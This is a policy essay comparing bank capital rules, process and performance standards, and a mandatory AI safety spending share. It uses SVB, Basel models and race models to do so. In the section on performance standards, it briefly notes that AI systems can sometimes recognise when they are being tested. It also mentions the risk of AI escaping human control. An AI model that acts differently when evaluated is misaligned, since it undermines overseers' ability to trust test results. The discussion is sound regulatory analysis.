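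The recession does not seem to explain the low estimates. It could have made any forecast from 2007 look too optimistic, but the same banks' estimates for the other group of loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards, and the gap between the groups continued through the recovery. Behn and colleagues also found the lowest estimates where banks had most to gain, for example at banks that were short of capital.

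Behn and colleagues found that when an existing loan moved to the model-based approach, the bank's estimate of its default risk did not change significantly, which suggests that banks did not simply rewrite their numbers. But by 2010, banks had underestimated defaults by about 1 percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For instance, a loan officer who doubts a company's management has less reason to record those doubts if they would raise the capital requirement.

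If the example bank's own models reduce the risk weight on its 40 of business loans from 100 to 85 percent, its risk-weighted assets fall from 60 to 54 and its CET1 ratio rises from 10 to 11.1 percent. The bank still has the same loans and the same equity of 6, but it could now lend more without raising money from its owners. The German banks that adopted the model-based approach did something similar, increasing their lending by about 9 percent relative to the others.

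### Silicon Valley Bank

California's financial regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023. In a review of its own supervision, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" of basic interest-rate and liquidity risk, and admitted that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. The bank's reported capital was above the required minimum. Its main losses were on bonds that had a low or zero risk weight because the borrowers were almost certain to repay.

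A bond can lose value even if the borrower never misses a payment. Suppose a ten-year government bond pays 1.5 percent interest a year. If interest rates rise and new bonds pay 4.5 percent, buyers will no longer pay full price for the old one, and a bond with a face value of 100 will sell for about 76. If the example bank's 20 of government bonds were all like this, they would now be worth about 15.3. The bank would have an unrealised loss of 4.7, meaning a loss on bonds it has not sold.

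The loss does not have to appear in the bank's capital ratio. Accounting rules let a bank record bonds at roughly what it paid for them if it intends to keep them until they mature. It must record bonds that it might sell earlier at their current price, but American rules allowed banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size to leave changes in that price out of their regulatory capital. The example bank could therefore still report equity of 6 and a CET1 ratio of 10 percent. With its bonds valued at market prices, it would have equity of about 1.3 and a ratio of 2.1 percent. If it held 30 in such bonds instead of 20, the loss would exceed its equity.

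This treatment makes some sense because a bank that keeps the bonds for ten years gets its money back in full and meanwhile pays depositors less than market interest rates. Both advantages depend on the depositors staying. If depositors withdraw 10 from the example bank, it must sell bonds that cost 13.1 to raise the cash, and it realizes a loss of 3.1. Its equity falls to 2.9 and its CET1 ratio to 4.8 percent, just above the minimum of 4.5. The remaining depositors can see that another withdrawal of 10 would wipe out most of the remaining equity, and the uninsured ones have good reason to leave before the others do.

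Silicon Valley Bank was unusually exposed to this danger. The Federal Reserve describes it as an outlier because of its concentrated business, its interest-rate risk and its heavy reliance on uninsured deposits. American deposit insurance normally covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and many of Silicon Valley Bank's customers were technology companies with far more than that in their accounts.

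A run can also threaten a bank that has made no losses. Suppose the example bank's bonds are still worth 20 and depositors ask for 40 in a single day. Selling the bonds covers half. The rest of the bank's money is in mortgages and business loans, which it cannot call in at once and could sell quickly only at a discount. The bank has enough assets to pay everyone eventually, but it cannot meet that day's withdrawals unless the central bank or another lender provides cash. A high capital ratio gives depositors less reason to panic, but it does not provide that cash.

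The usual stress test would not have given much warning either. The Federal Reserve's severe scenarios at the time centred on deep recessions in which interest rates fell. Old low-interest bonds gain value when rates fall, so the test would have made the bank's largest risk look like a strength. The 2026 scenario also omits rising rates. The Federal Reserve now plans to invite public comment on its scenarios each year, which will let outsiders point out such omissions but also give banks more time to arrange their assets to suit the test.

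Congress relaxed the rules for banks of SVB's size in 2018, so SVB faced lower capital and liquidity requirements. regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's conclusion that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made it more resilient. This assessment is fair. More capital would have covered more of the unrealised loss and might have reassured some depositors, but it would not have changed how quickly the rest could withdraw their money.

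### Correcting the measurements

Defenders of capital requirements can reply that several of these failures were errors in counting losses, which regulators can find and correct. Defaults are recorded, so anyone with access to the register can compare them with a bank's estimates. Behn and colleagues did this to show that banks had understated their risk, and supervisors can do the same. In a 2013 review of 25 German banks' loans, the European Central Bank made the banks set aside about €3 billion more for losses on business loans, or 0.5 percent of their lending to companies. The adjustment tended to be larger at banks that assessed more loans with their own models.

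An independent estimate also seems to help. Behn and colleagues found less understatement for companies that had a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because a supervisor could easily compare the rating with the bank's own figure. Only about one company in a thousand had such a rating, so this evidence is limited. A supervisor can also demand extra capital when it doubts a bank's model, which may rest on wrong assumptions or leave too much out. Beyer and Kund's *Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital add-ons in internal ratings-based models* examines how supervisors use these requirements.

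The error at Silicon Valley Bank would have been easier still to correct. Bonds of this kind trade every day, so a regulator could have subtracted the unrealised losses from the bank's capital without using a model. For the example bank, the correction is 6 minus 4.7. Regulators can correct capital figures this way because the mistake and the capital are both measured in money. If a bank's assets are worth 3 less than it reported, its capital is also 3 less. An auditor who finds that an AI developer has counted 3 of ordinary research as safety work learns how much money is missing from the safety budget, but not how much more dangerous the company's models are.

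But correction may come too late to help. The European Central Bank's review came six years after German banks began using their own models. American regulators had known for decades that rising interest rates could ruin a bank, since many savings banks had failed that way in the 1980s. They still allowed Silicon Valley Bank to leave the losses out of its capital ratio. A missing scenario is harder to correct than a wrong price, because regulators must first think of it. They can reduce this problem by testing banks against several scenarios or by requiring more capital than any scenario calls for. Regulators raised capital requirements generally after the 2008 crisis, and the IMF (2016) judged that this left banking systems better able to handle losses, though economists still disagreed about the best level.

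Better measurement helps least against a run. Reporting a loss promptly gives supervisors time to act, but it may also prompt depositors to leave sooner. Regulators therefore require large banks to keep enough cash and easily sold assets to meet sudden withdrawals, and central banks lend to sound banks that run short of cash. Jordà and colleagues found that banks' funding predicts crises better than their capital does, which supports giving these protections at least as much attention as the capital ratio.

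## Input, process and performance standards

Bank capital requirements and safety spending mandates both govern what a firm must do before anything goes wrong. Scholars of regulation classify such rules by whether they specify what a firm puts in, how it manages its risks, or what result it achieves.

### Three rules for one chemical plant

Suppose a chemical plant stores a toxic solvent beside a river, and the danger is that the solvent leaks into the water.

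An input standard specifies the resources a plant's owner must commit to safety, such as $2 million a year for maintenance, four safety engineers or a certain type of valve. An inspector checks the accounts, the payroll or the valve. An owner who has spent the required $2 million complies even if the plant leaks solvent.

A process standard requires a firm to analyse and manage its own risks. American chemical plants have had to meet one since 1992, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a rule on dangerous chemical processes. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, trace the rule to the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. The rule requires a plant to work out what could go wrong in each process that uses a listed chemical, rank the processes by factors such as how many workers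 are at risk, and identify ways to reduce the danger. The plant must then write operating procedures for normal running and for emergencies, certify them every year and audit its compliance every three years. OSHA checks that the plant has taken these steps, but lets it choose equipment such as valves.

A performance standard sets the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. The plant might have to keep its releases below 10 litres a year. The owner can buy better valves, train the staff or use less solvent, and the inspector measures what reaches the river. A plant that spends $10 million on maintenance still breaks the rule if it releases 11 litres.

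To write a good input standard for a chemical plant, the regulator must know which inputs prevent leaks. For a process standard, it must be able to tell a good safety plan from a bad one. A performance standard requires less knowledge of how to prevent leaks, but somebody has to measure them and decide how much leakage is tolerable. If the regulator gets any of this wrong, a plant can comply with the law and still pollute the river.

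### How alike the firms are, and how visible the harm is

Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's work into planning, acting and output, which includes effects on society such as pollution and injuries. Process standards, which they call management-based regulation, apply to the planning stage. Rules that prescribe equipment or methods apply to the acting stage, and performance standards apply to the output.

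Coglianese and Lazer argue that any of these rules could work perfectly if regulators could find out and enforce everything at no cost. In practice, the choice depends mainly on how much it costs the government to measure the harm, or something that closely tracks it, and on how much the regulated firms differ from one another and change over time.

| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms varied or technology changing |
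|---|---|---|
| **Harm cheap to measure** | Equipment rule or performance standard | Performance standard |
| **Harm costly to measure** | Equipment rule | Process standard |

When a regulator can measure the harm cheaply, a performance standard usually costs less than an equipment rule because each firm can look for its own cheapest solution. An equipment rule suits an industry in which one solution works nearly everywhere. A process standard makes the most sense when the regulator can neither measure the harm nor find a solution that fits every firm. The firms then know much more than the regulator, and the process standard is meant to make them use that knowledge.

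Whether they will use it depends on what they stand to gain. Coglianese and Lazer model this in two steps. A firm first decides whether to pay for an analysis of its risks, and then whether to act on the results. Suppose the analysis costs the chemical plant 2, and the owner expects the repairs it suggests to bring a net saving of 1. He won't order it voluntarily. If the law requires the analysis and it turns up a repair with a net saving of 3, he will make the repair without further pressure.

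A Massachusetts law requires firms to analyse how they use toxic chemicals and write a plan to use less, but it does not require them to carry out the plan. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80 percent of facilities had nevertheless carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

But the analysis may recommend a repair that costs the owner 5 more than it saves him, and he will then ignore the recommendation unless the law also requires him to act. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common situation is probably this one, in which the firm would not pay for the analysis voluntarily and would not gain from acting on it. The regulator also cannot just order firms to carry out whatever plans they make, because firms would then have a reason to make none or to hide the expensive findings.

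A safety share has the same weakness as a duty only to plan, because it requires an AI developer to fund research into dangers and remedies but not to act on the findings. The developer will probably use research that leads to a more reliable product. But if the research shows that a profitable model needs another six months of work, the developer, like the owner facing an expensive repair, has a financial reason not to do it.

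### Means and ends

Many regulators call process standards "performance-based" because they give firms a lot of freedom, even though they require actions rather than a particular result. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) avoids this confusion by sorting rules according to whether they prescribe a means or an end, and whether they target one cause of the problem (micro) or the problem as a whole (macro). The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, wrote the report about the oil and gas industries. The examples below come from the report's chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*.

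| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **One cause (micro)** | Install a particular type of valve | Limit sulphur dioxide emissions; show that everyone can leave a building within a set time |
| **Whole problem (macro)** | Analyse the risks and run a safety management programme | Keep the workplace free of recognised hazards; pay for the damage from an oil spill |

Most input standards belong in the top left, most performance standards in the top right, and process standards in the bottom left. The bottom right includes legal liability, which the three-way division leaves out. For example, a firm that must pay for spills has a reason to prevent them, even if no rule specifies how.

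A rule's type does not determine how much freedom it gives. In 2007 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut one of its limits on engine emissions by nearly 90 percent. Manufacturers were allowed to choose how to meet the limit, but most had to install catalytic converters because nothing else available at the time worked. The National Academies point out that, in the short term, such a strict limit is as constraining as an order to install the device. A safety share, by contrast, prescribes a means but can leave a developer free to choose almost any research that counts as safety.

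### The economics of inputs and results

#### Five ways to cut pollution

One economic objection to input standards is that they achieve the same result at a higher cost and may change what a firm produces in unexpected ways. *The Effects on Production and Profits of Different Forms of Pollution Control* (Helfand, 1988) works out these effects for five kinds of standard. Helfand's 1991 article in the *American Economic Review*, *Standards versus Standards*, addresses the same question. She models a firm that maximises profit, cannot influence prices and uses two inputs. Both inputs increase output, with diminishing returns, but one increases pollution and the other reduces it. She sets each standard to produce the same level of pollution.

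The chemical plant, for example, buys x units of solvent at a price of 2 and y units of skilled labour at a price of 4, and sells its product at a price of 1. Skilled workers make more of the product and also prevent leaks.

output = 12x − x²/2 + 6y − y²/2

leaks = x − y

Without regulation, the plant earns the most by using 10 units of solvent and 2 of labour, and leaks total 8. The regulator wants to halve them to 4.

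| Rule | Solvent | Labour | Output | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (leaks of 8) | 10 | 2 | 80 | 52 |
| Maximum output | 4 | 0 | 40 | 32 |
| Maximum solvent | 6 | 2 | 64 | 44 |
| Maximum leaks | 8 | 4 | 80 | 48 |
| Maximum leaks per unit of output | 8.3 | 4.3 | 81.6 | 47.9 |
| Minimum labour | 10 | 6 | 88 | 44 |

The numbers are invented, but the order of the rules by output is Helfand's general result. So is her finding that a direct limit on pollution leaves the firm with the most profit. (She assumes that pollution rises faster than the use of the polluting input. Here it rises in proportion, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

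The minimum-labour rule is the most similar to compulsory safety spending. Under this rule, the plant uses as much solvent as it did without regulation and produces more. In Helfand's model, use of the polluting input can rise if the extra labour makes that input more productive. Something similar could happen at an AI developer because, as Gan acknowledges, legitimate safety work can also advance capability.

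However, a safety share is a ratio, and none of Helfand's five standards is a ratio between two inputs. In the example, requiring about 54 units of labour for every 100 of solvent would also reduce leaks to 4. Output would be 83.3 and profit 47.6, barely less than under a direct limit on leaks, so on these figures a well-chosen ratio is a reasonable rule.

The regulator could choose the right ratio only because it knew that each unit of labour prevents one unit of leaks. If it prevents only half a unit, the plant will still use 8.6 units of solvent and 4.6 of labour, because the law and the prices are the same, but leaks will be 6.3 units instead of 4. Under a direct limit, leaks would stay at 4 and the plant would bear the extra cost. Helfand's comparison leaves out this difference because it starts from standards that all lead to the same amount of pollution. The difference is probably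 the most important one for AI, because nobody knows how much risk a given amount of research removes.

#### Compulsory spending in the steel industry

A 1980 study of the steel industry by Vinod Thomas, summarised by Helfand, compared a limit on emissions with several other rules, including mandatory spending on pollution control. The spending rule cost society 30 to 40 percent more than the emissions limit, but both cost little, about 1 to 1.4 percent of the value of the steel. Restricting the polluting fuel directly cost about 30 percent of that value, so a spending rule can be much better than a badly chosen restriction. Steel is probably a favourable case for spending rules, because engineers can measure the effects of pollution equipment, while an AI developer would be buying research, whose effects are harder to measure.

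Helfand also considers who benefits from the form of a rule. American law required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, although many could have cut pollution by burning low-sulphur coal. Most of that coal came from western states, and eastern politicians wanted to protect mining jobs at home. Helfand expects those who supply a required input, such as workers, to prefer rules that increase its use. A safety share would give safety researchers and sellers of computing power a similar interest in the percentage. That could make the rule harder to repeal, but their interest would not depend on whether the spending reduced risk.

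#### When watching effort is better

The theoretical case for monitoring inputs is stronger than these results suggest. Fahad Khalil and Jacques Lawarrée (1995), in *Input versus Output Monitoring*, study an employer who does not know a worker's ability and can monitor either effort or output. They conclude that the choice of which to monitor depends on who keeps the product.

Suppose a landowner wants a fence that a skilled builder can finish in 50 hours and an unskilled one in 100. If she can count the hours, she pays for the time worked, and a skilled builder gains nothing by pretending to be slow. If she can see only the fence, she must offer enough to pay for 100 hours or risk an unskilled builder turning her down. A skilled builder would then get 100 hours' pay for 50 hours of work, so counting hours is better for her. When the worker instead keeps the product and pays the employer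 a fee, his skill affects his own income. Counting hours then no longer removes his reason to hide his skill, and monitoring output is the better choice.

The public is in the landowner's position because it receives much of the benefit of AI safety, and this seems to favour monitoring inputs. But the landowner counts hours of work on the fence, while a regulator enforcing a safety share would see money that a company has classified as safety spending, which is weaker evidence of effort. The developer also keeps the profits from any research that improves its products. Khalil and Lawarrée's result therefore supports a rule on observable safety work more than one on budgets.

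#### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, asks when the law should require firms to take particular precautions and when it should make them pay for the harm they cause. Liability has the advantage when firms understand their risks better than the regulator does. It also tends to be cheaper to administer, because courts get involved only after harm occurs. Regulation in advance has the advantage when a firm could not pay for the harm, or would probably escape a lawsuit because the harm is hard to trace or affects many people slightly.

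Frontier AI developers know more about their models than any agency does, which favors liability, but the worst accidents could cost more than a developer owns, which favors regulation. In a companion paper of the same year, Shavell shows that it can be best to use both. The required precautions can then be less strict than under regulation alone, because liability gives the more dangerous firms a reason to do more than the minimum.

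### Where a safety share and a capital ratio fit

#### A rule about cost

A safety share is an input standard, but it regulates spending, which is one step further from the result than equipment or staff. A developer spends money on researchers and computing power, the researchers run experiments, and the experiments may lead to safer models. A rule requiring four safety engineers would at least ensure that the developer had them, while a spending rule doesn't specify what the developer must buy.

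The main argument for input standards is that some results are too hard to measure. Fullerton (2001), comparing pollution policies, notes that authorities who cannot measure emissions can at least enforce the installation of a scrubber or a catalytic converter. This works because engineers have measured how much pollution a scrubber removes, so an inspector who finds one in working order can infer a good deal about emissions. An auditor can infer much less about the safety of a developer's next model from seeing that the developer spent $500 million on safety research.

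Regulating spending has an advantage over regulating equipment that bears on Coglianese and Lazer's second condition. AI changes so quickly that a law requiring a particular safety technique could be out of date within a year. A law that requires developers to spend a percentage of their budget on safety lets them move the money to better techniques as researchers discover them, but the regulator gives up control over what the money buys.

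The spending share's place on the National Academies' grid depends on how a law defines safety. A share reserved for one purpose, such as protecting models against theft, targets a single cause. A share covering the broad list that Bengio and colleagues propose comes closer to targeting the whole problem. It would then fall in the same square as a process standard, but without the analysis and written plan that make a process standard useful.

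#### Is capital an input standard too?

Bank capital requirements could be called an input standard, like a safety spending share, though supervisors have had more time to refine them. A critic of the bank comparison might therefore be too quick to contrast the two. A supervisor checks a bank's capital in its accounts, and a bank can comply and still fail, as Silicon Valley Bank did. Jordà and colleagues also found little sign that higher capital ratios prevented banking crises, which gives this view some support.

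Suppose the law requires the chemical plant to build a wall around its solvent tank, high enough to hold everything in the tank. This looks like an input standard because the wall is a piece of equipment. The wall doesn't make leaks less likely, but anyone can calculate the volume it would hold and compare that with the volume of the tank. If the wall is sound and the tank holds 1,000 litres, a leak of up to 1,000 litres will not reach the river, whether a valve failed or a forklift hit the tank.

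Capital works in much the same way. The example bank's equity of 6 covers any loss up to 6, whether or not any research succeeds. But nobody can say what size of accident $100 million of safety research would cover.

Regulators base the size of the capital requirement on estimated losses, much as they would base the height of a wall around a storage tank on the tank's size. The Federal Reserve's stress test resembles a requirement to show that everyone can leave a building within a set time, which the National Academies classify as a rule about ends. A bank also has some choice in how it reaches the required ratio, just as a plant with a limit on leaks can install better valves or use less solvent.

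Capital is an input with an uncertain effect if the aim is to prevent bank failures, but a capital ratio is close to a performance standard if the aim is to protect creditors from losses of a stated size. Even then, it depends on honest accounts and a sensible loss scenario. The German banks that underestimated their borrowers' risk had, in effect, persuaded the regulator that their potential losses were smaller than they were.

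Like liability, capital makes a bank's owners bear more of the cost of a failed gamble, but a safety share does not make a developer's owners pay more if a model causes harm.

A law could require developers to devote a larger share of their spending to safety as a model's measured danger rises, much as regulators set bank capital according to estimated losses. The required spending would still have no calculable relation to the harm it prevents, whereas each dollar of a bank's equity absorbs a dollar of losses before creditors lose anything.

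### Process or performance standards for AI

#### The case for a leash

If a fixed input gives weak assurance about AI, a regulator can consider process or performance standards instead. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, the lawyer Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum (2025) argue for process standards. They object to the popular idea that AI needs regulatory guardrails. Guardrails work on a road whose course is known, they argue, but AI systems have too many uses and change too quickly for a regulator to set fixed limits in advance. They want the law to make companies keep hold of their AI systems, as an owner keeps hold of a dog's leash while letting the dog explore.

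In practice, a company would have to document what its AI system is for, identify how it could fail, take precautions, check whether they work and revise them. The law could also require adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave, and an outside audit of the company's procedures. To show what this might achieve, Coglianese and Crum discuss a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her as a pedestrian. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night.

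They accept performance tests for some AI systems. An AI system that controls a car's brakes can take the same test as any other braking system, because its task is narrow and well defined. A general-purpose model has so many uses that a single test would cover only a small part of what it can do. Such models belong in the bottom right square of Coglianese and Lazer's table, where firms or their technology vary and harm is hard to measure.

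Frontier developers may not be as varied as the argument supposes. *Leashes, not guardrails* covers AI in general, from film recommendations to cancer screening, and much of that variety comes from how AI is used. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to require government approval of frontier models, points out that developers build these models in a fairly standard way and that only a few firms can afford to. Uniform rules are more practical when firms are similar. But Coglianese and Lazer's condition also requires the technology to stay stable over time, and frontier AI clearly does not.

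The evidence that process standards work is encouraging but thin. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in states that required firms to plan for it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to analyse their hazards. They add that good results are "never guaranteed". The National Academies' closing chapter, *Summary Assessment*, is more cautious. It finds that claims that one type of regulation is better than another are too often anecdotal, and that little systematic research exists on which type works where.

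Process standards also require a lot of time and skill from the regulator. The American offshore oil regulator has about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, according to the National Academies. That was enough when inspectors used checklists to confirm that equipment was in place and working. Judging a company's whole system for managing risk takes longer and requires different skills. Canada's pipeline regulator reported that one such audit could take nearly a year. Its American counterpart struggles to keep qualified staff because private companies pay more. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to supervise, but it would compete for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world.

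#### The case for limits on risk

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a performance standard, under which a regulator would decide how much of each kind of risk is acceptable and a developer would have to show that its activities stay below that level. Its illustrative thresholds include 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons or for AI systems escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The paper does not give a period for these probabilities. A real rule would need one, because a risk of 1 in 100,000 a day is much greater than the same risk over a decade.

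The burden of proof would fall on the developer, as it does in some other dangerous industries. The designer of a nuclear reactor must show that the expected frequency of core damage is less than once in 10,000 years. Regulators cannot observe a reactor for long enough to check this, so the designer must argue from evidence about the parts and how they interact. For AI, Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, along with evidence about the company, such as its security and emergency plans.

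This approach addresses the weakness of a safety share. A developer could spend as much or as little as it liked, but it would still have to show that the risk was low enough. A company that found a cheaper way to make its models safe would save money, whereas under a fixed share it would have to keep spending the same percentage.

Compliance with a performance standard can be hard to measure. Suppose a rule required a model to give dangerous instructions in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations. To show this with 95 percent confidence, a developer would need about 300,000 independent test conversations with no failures. That is feasible, but the result would apply only if the tests resembled real use, and Wasil and colleagues note evidence that AI systems can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Compliance with a threshold for a worldwide catastrophe would be even harder to show,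 because developers cannot run repeated trials of the catastrophe itself.

Near misses and small accidents on oil platforms are common enough to count, but the National Academies warn that such data may not track the risk of a major accident closely enough to support an enforceable limit. A company can reduce falls and burns among its workers without making an explosion much less likely. A limit on an AI model's everyday errors could likewise fail to address the danger of losing control of it. *Certified Safe* lists two related obstacles to approving frontier models: writing specific and complete enough requirements, and designing reliable experiments to show that a model meets them.

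Offshore regulators set specific requirements for dangers they understand well, and also require each operator to find and manage the dangers particular to its own platform. Coglianese and Crum accept a similar mixture for AI. For instance, a law might prescribe how a chatbot must respond to someone who asks for instructions for self-harm, while a general duty to manage risk covers problems no one has yet specified. The same division seems sensible for frontier models. Where a test measures a danger reasonably well, such as a model's ability to carry out a particular kind of cyberattack, a performance standard gives more assurance than a plan or a budget. A process standard is still useful where no such test exists, because it at least makes the developer look for the danger and show an outsider what it found.

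## What a fixed safety share can and cannot guarantee

A fixed safety share ensures that a developer spends a certain fraction of its budget on safety. People who propose one also expect the spending to make AI less dangerous, and that expectation depends on a longer argument:

1. Left to themselves, AI developers spend too little on safety.
2. A required share makes them spend more.
3. More spending on safety lowers the risk.

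If all three statements are true, a required share lowers the risk. There are good reasons to think that developers spend too little, but it is much less clear how much a law would raise their total effort or how much danger the extra money would remove.

### Do developers spend too little?

Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety in one week of 2026, according to a company estimate that Gan reports. The estimate relies on best-effort labels, and other companies' shares may differ. Six percent is far below the third that Bengio and colleagues recommend, but a low share does not prove that a company spends too little, because it may have found little safety work worth funding. Supporters of a mandate must also explain why developers would turn down safety work that is worth its cost.

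One reason developers underinvest in safety research is that their rivals benefit from it too. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would save each of three developers $60 million in future accident costs. If one developer pays for it and publishes the results, the three together save $180 million, a net gain of $80 million. But the developer that paid is $40 million worse off, so each waits for another to do it. Economists call something that benefits everyone, whoever pays for it, a public good. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that frontier developers undersupply safety research for this reason, and because much of its cost is fixed and comes upfront.

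A safety share solves only part of this problem, because developers must spend the money but need not publish what they learn. If all three run the same project in secret, they spend $300 million to save $180 million. The public-good argument therefore supports a duty to publish results, or central funding, at least as much as it supports a safety share. Jones (2025) ends *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

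An AI system could harm many people who are neither its developer nor its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. It gives the example of fake intimate images, whose victims suffer harm that the developer does not.

Bengio and colleagues warn that competition adds to the problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the time lost to safety testing an "alignment tax" and argues that the fear of coming second outweighs the value of waiting. Even the fear of a global disaster may not slow a company down, because holding back gives it little protection if a rival would cause the disaster anyway.

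Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on this race. Three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them would cost all three everything. Gan works out how much safer another month of delay must make the industry before a lab accepts it. The unit is cumulative hazard, in which 0.01 is roughly a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Labs that decided together would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.0025. A lab deciding alone would require about 0.083, or 33 times as much:

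- 0.0025 because it would receive its profits later
- 0.005 because it ignores the danger to its two rivals
- 0.075 because a delay would reduce its chance of winning the prize

The last figure rests on an assumption rather than a measurement. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then chose the strength of competition that would produce that share.

Competition can also encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several that build competing products on it. The product companies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. This supports requiring a safety share from frontier developers more than it supports requiring one from every company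 that uses their models.

### How much would be enough?

Jones calculates how much society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. American agencies value a life saved at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per person. But the right amount to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1 percent over a decade. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year.

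Jones then ran 10 million simulations with other values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the simulations. In the remaining third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

One percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, and a third of a $10 billion research budget is only about 1 percent of that. Jones's results therefore support the claim that society spends too little on safety, but they are less useful for choosing a percentage for developers, even setting aside that he studies a whole economy. In his results, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP if spending a year's GDP would remove 50 percent of the removable risk. The best amount falls to 12.5 percent if that spending would remove 80 percent of the risk, because less money would be enough,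 and to 7.2 percent if it would remove only 20 percent, because each dollar would do less good. A legislature that learned safety research worked better than expected could not tell from that alone whether to raise or lower the share.

### Does a required share raise spending?

A required share of 20 percent adds nothing at a developer that already spends 25 percent. A developer at 6 percent would have to more than triple its safety spending, but its total safety effort might rise by less. Suppose it spends $1 billion on safety research and another $1 billion on monitoring its models, which does not count toward the requirement. If the law requires $2 billion of research, the developer could pay for the increase by ending the monitoring, a substitution economists call crowding out. Its reported safety spending would double, but its total would still be $2 billion.

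Required safety work can also make labs less cautious. A lab that has made its models safer may feel able to develop the next ones faster, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Gan tests this by requiring all three racing labs in the model to put 25 percent of their compute into safety instead of 5 percent. If they kept capability research at 50 percent, the model's equations imply that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 46 percent. Instead, the labs raise capability research to 75 percent, all their remaining compute. This cancels about a quarter of the reduction, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent.

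The model probably exaggerates this response, because its labs earn nothing from serving customers and can freely switch that compute to research. But the incentive behind it is real. A safety share applies to every lab, so meeting it puts none at a disadvantage, but each still gains as much as before by arriving first. In the same model, a rule delaying all three labs by up to 12 months would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent, with safety still at 5 percent of compute. The racing argument is a good reason for a rule that binds every competitor, but it supports a limit on speed more directly than it supports a safety share.

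### From spending to lower risk

#### A worked example

Effective safety spending is the part of labelled safety spending that reduces risk. It includes a study that finds a flaw in a model and leads to a repair, but not one that repeats known results, even if an auditor correctly classifies that study as safety research.

Let S be a developer's safety spending and C its other research spending, both in billions of dollars a year, and let q be the effective fraction of S. Suppose the yearly risk of a serious accident is

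risk = 1% × (C/8) × exp(−qS/2)

The numbers are invented. Risk rises in proportion to other research, and every $1.4 billion of effective safety spending halves the risk. Each additional billion therefore removes less risk than the one before. With C at 8, the first billion of effective spending removes 0.39 percentage points, the second 0.24 and the third 0.14.

The last column of the table uses a different formula, in which returns fall faster: 1% × (C/8) ÷ (1 + qS/2).

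| Budget | Safety share | q | Effective safety spending | Risk | Risk if returns fall faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | – | 0 | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| 10 | 20% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.41% | 0.53% |
| 10 | 20% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.74% | 0.77% |
| 20 | 20% | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.33% | 0.71% |
| 20 | 20% | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.10% | 1.25% |
| 10 | 33% | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.43% | 0.50% |

Two developers each have a budget of $10 billion and spend 20 percent of it on safety, so both comply with a 20 percent rule. The risk is 0.41 percent at the first developer, where q is 0.9, and 0.74 percent at the second, where q is 0.3. If both double their budgets and keep the same safety share, the risk falls to 0.33 percent at the first and rises to 1.10 percent at the second.

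Raising the share can also increase the risk. Suppose the law raises it from 20 percent to a third, and the developer cannot find enough good projects or relabels ordinary work to comply. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.4, labelled safety spending rises from $2 billion to $3.3 billion, but effective spending falls from $1.8 billion to $1.3 billion. The risk is then 0.43 percent, slightly more than before. If q had stayed at 0.9, the risk would have fallen to 0.19 percent.

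#### What depends on the formula

The difference between the two compliant developers appears under any formula in which effective spending lowers risk, as long as one developer's spending is more effective.

The effect of a growing budget depends on which formula is right. Under the first, a developer that keeps a 20 percent share eventually becomes safer as it grows, because effective spending reduces risk exponentially while other research raises it only in proportion. The risk peaks at a budget of about $11 billion if q is 0.9 and $33 billion if q is 0.3. If returns fall faster, as in the last column, the risk keeps rising with the budget for both values of q. Nobody has enough data on AI accidents to choose between the two formulas, so anyone who claims that a fixed share keeps safety in step with growth is guessing about returns to research.

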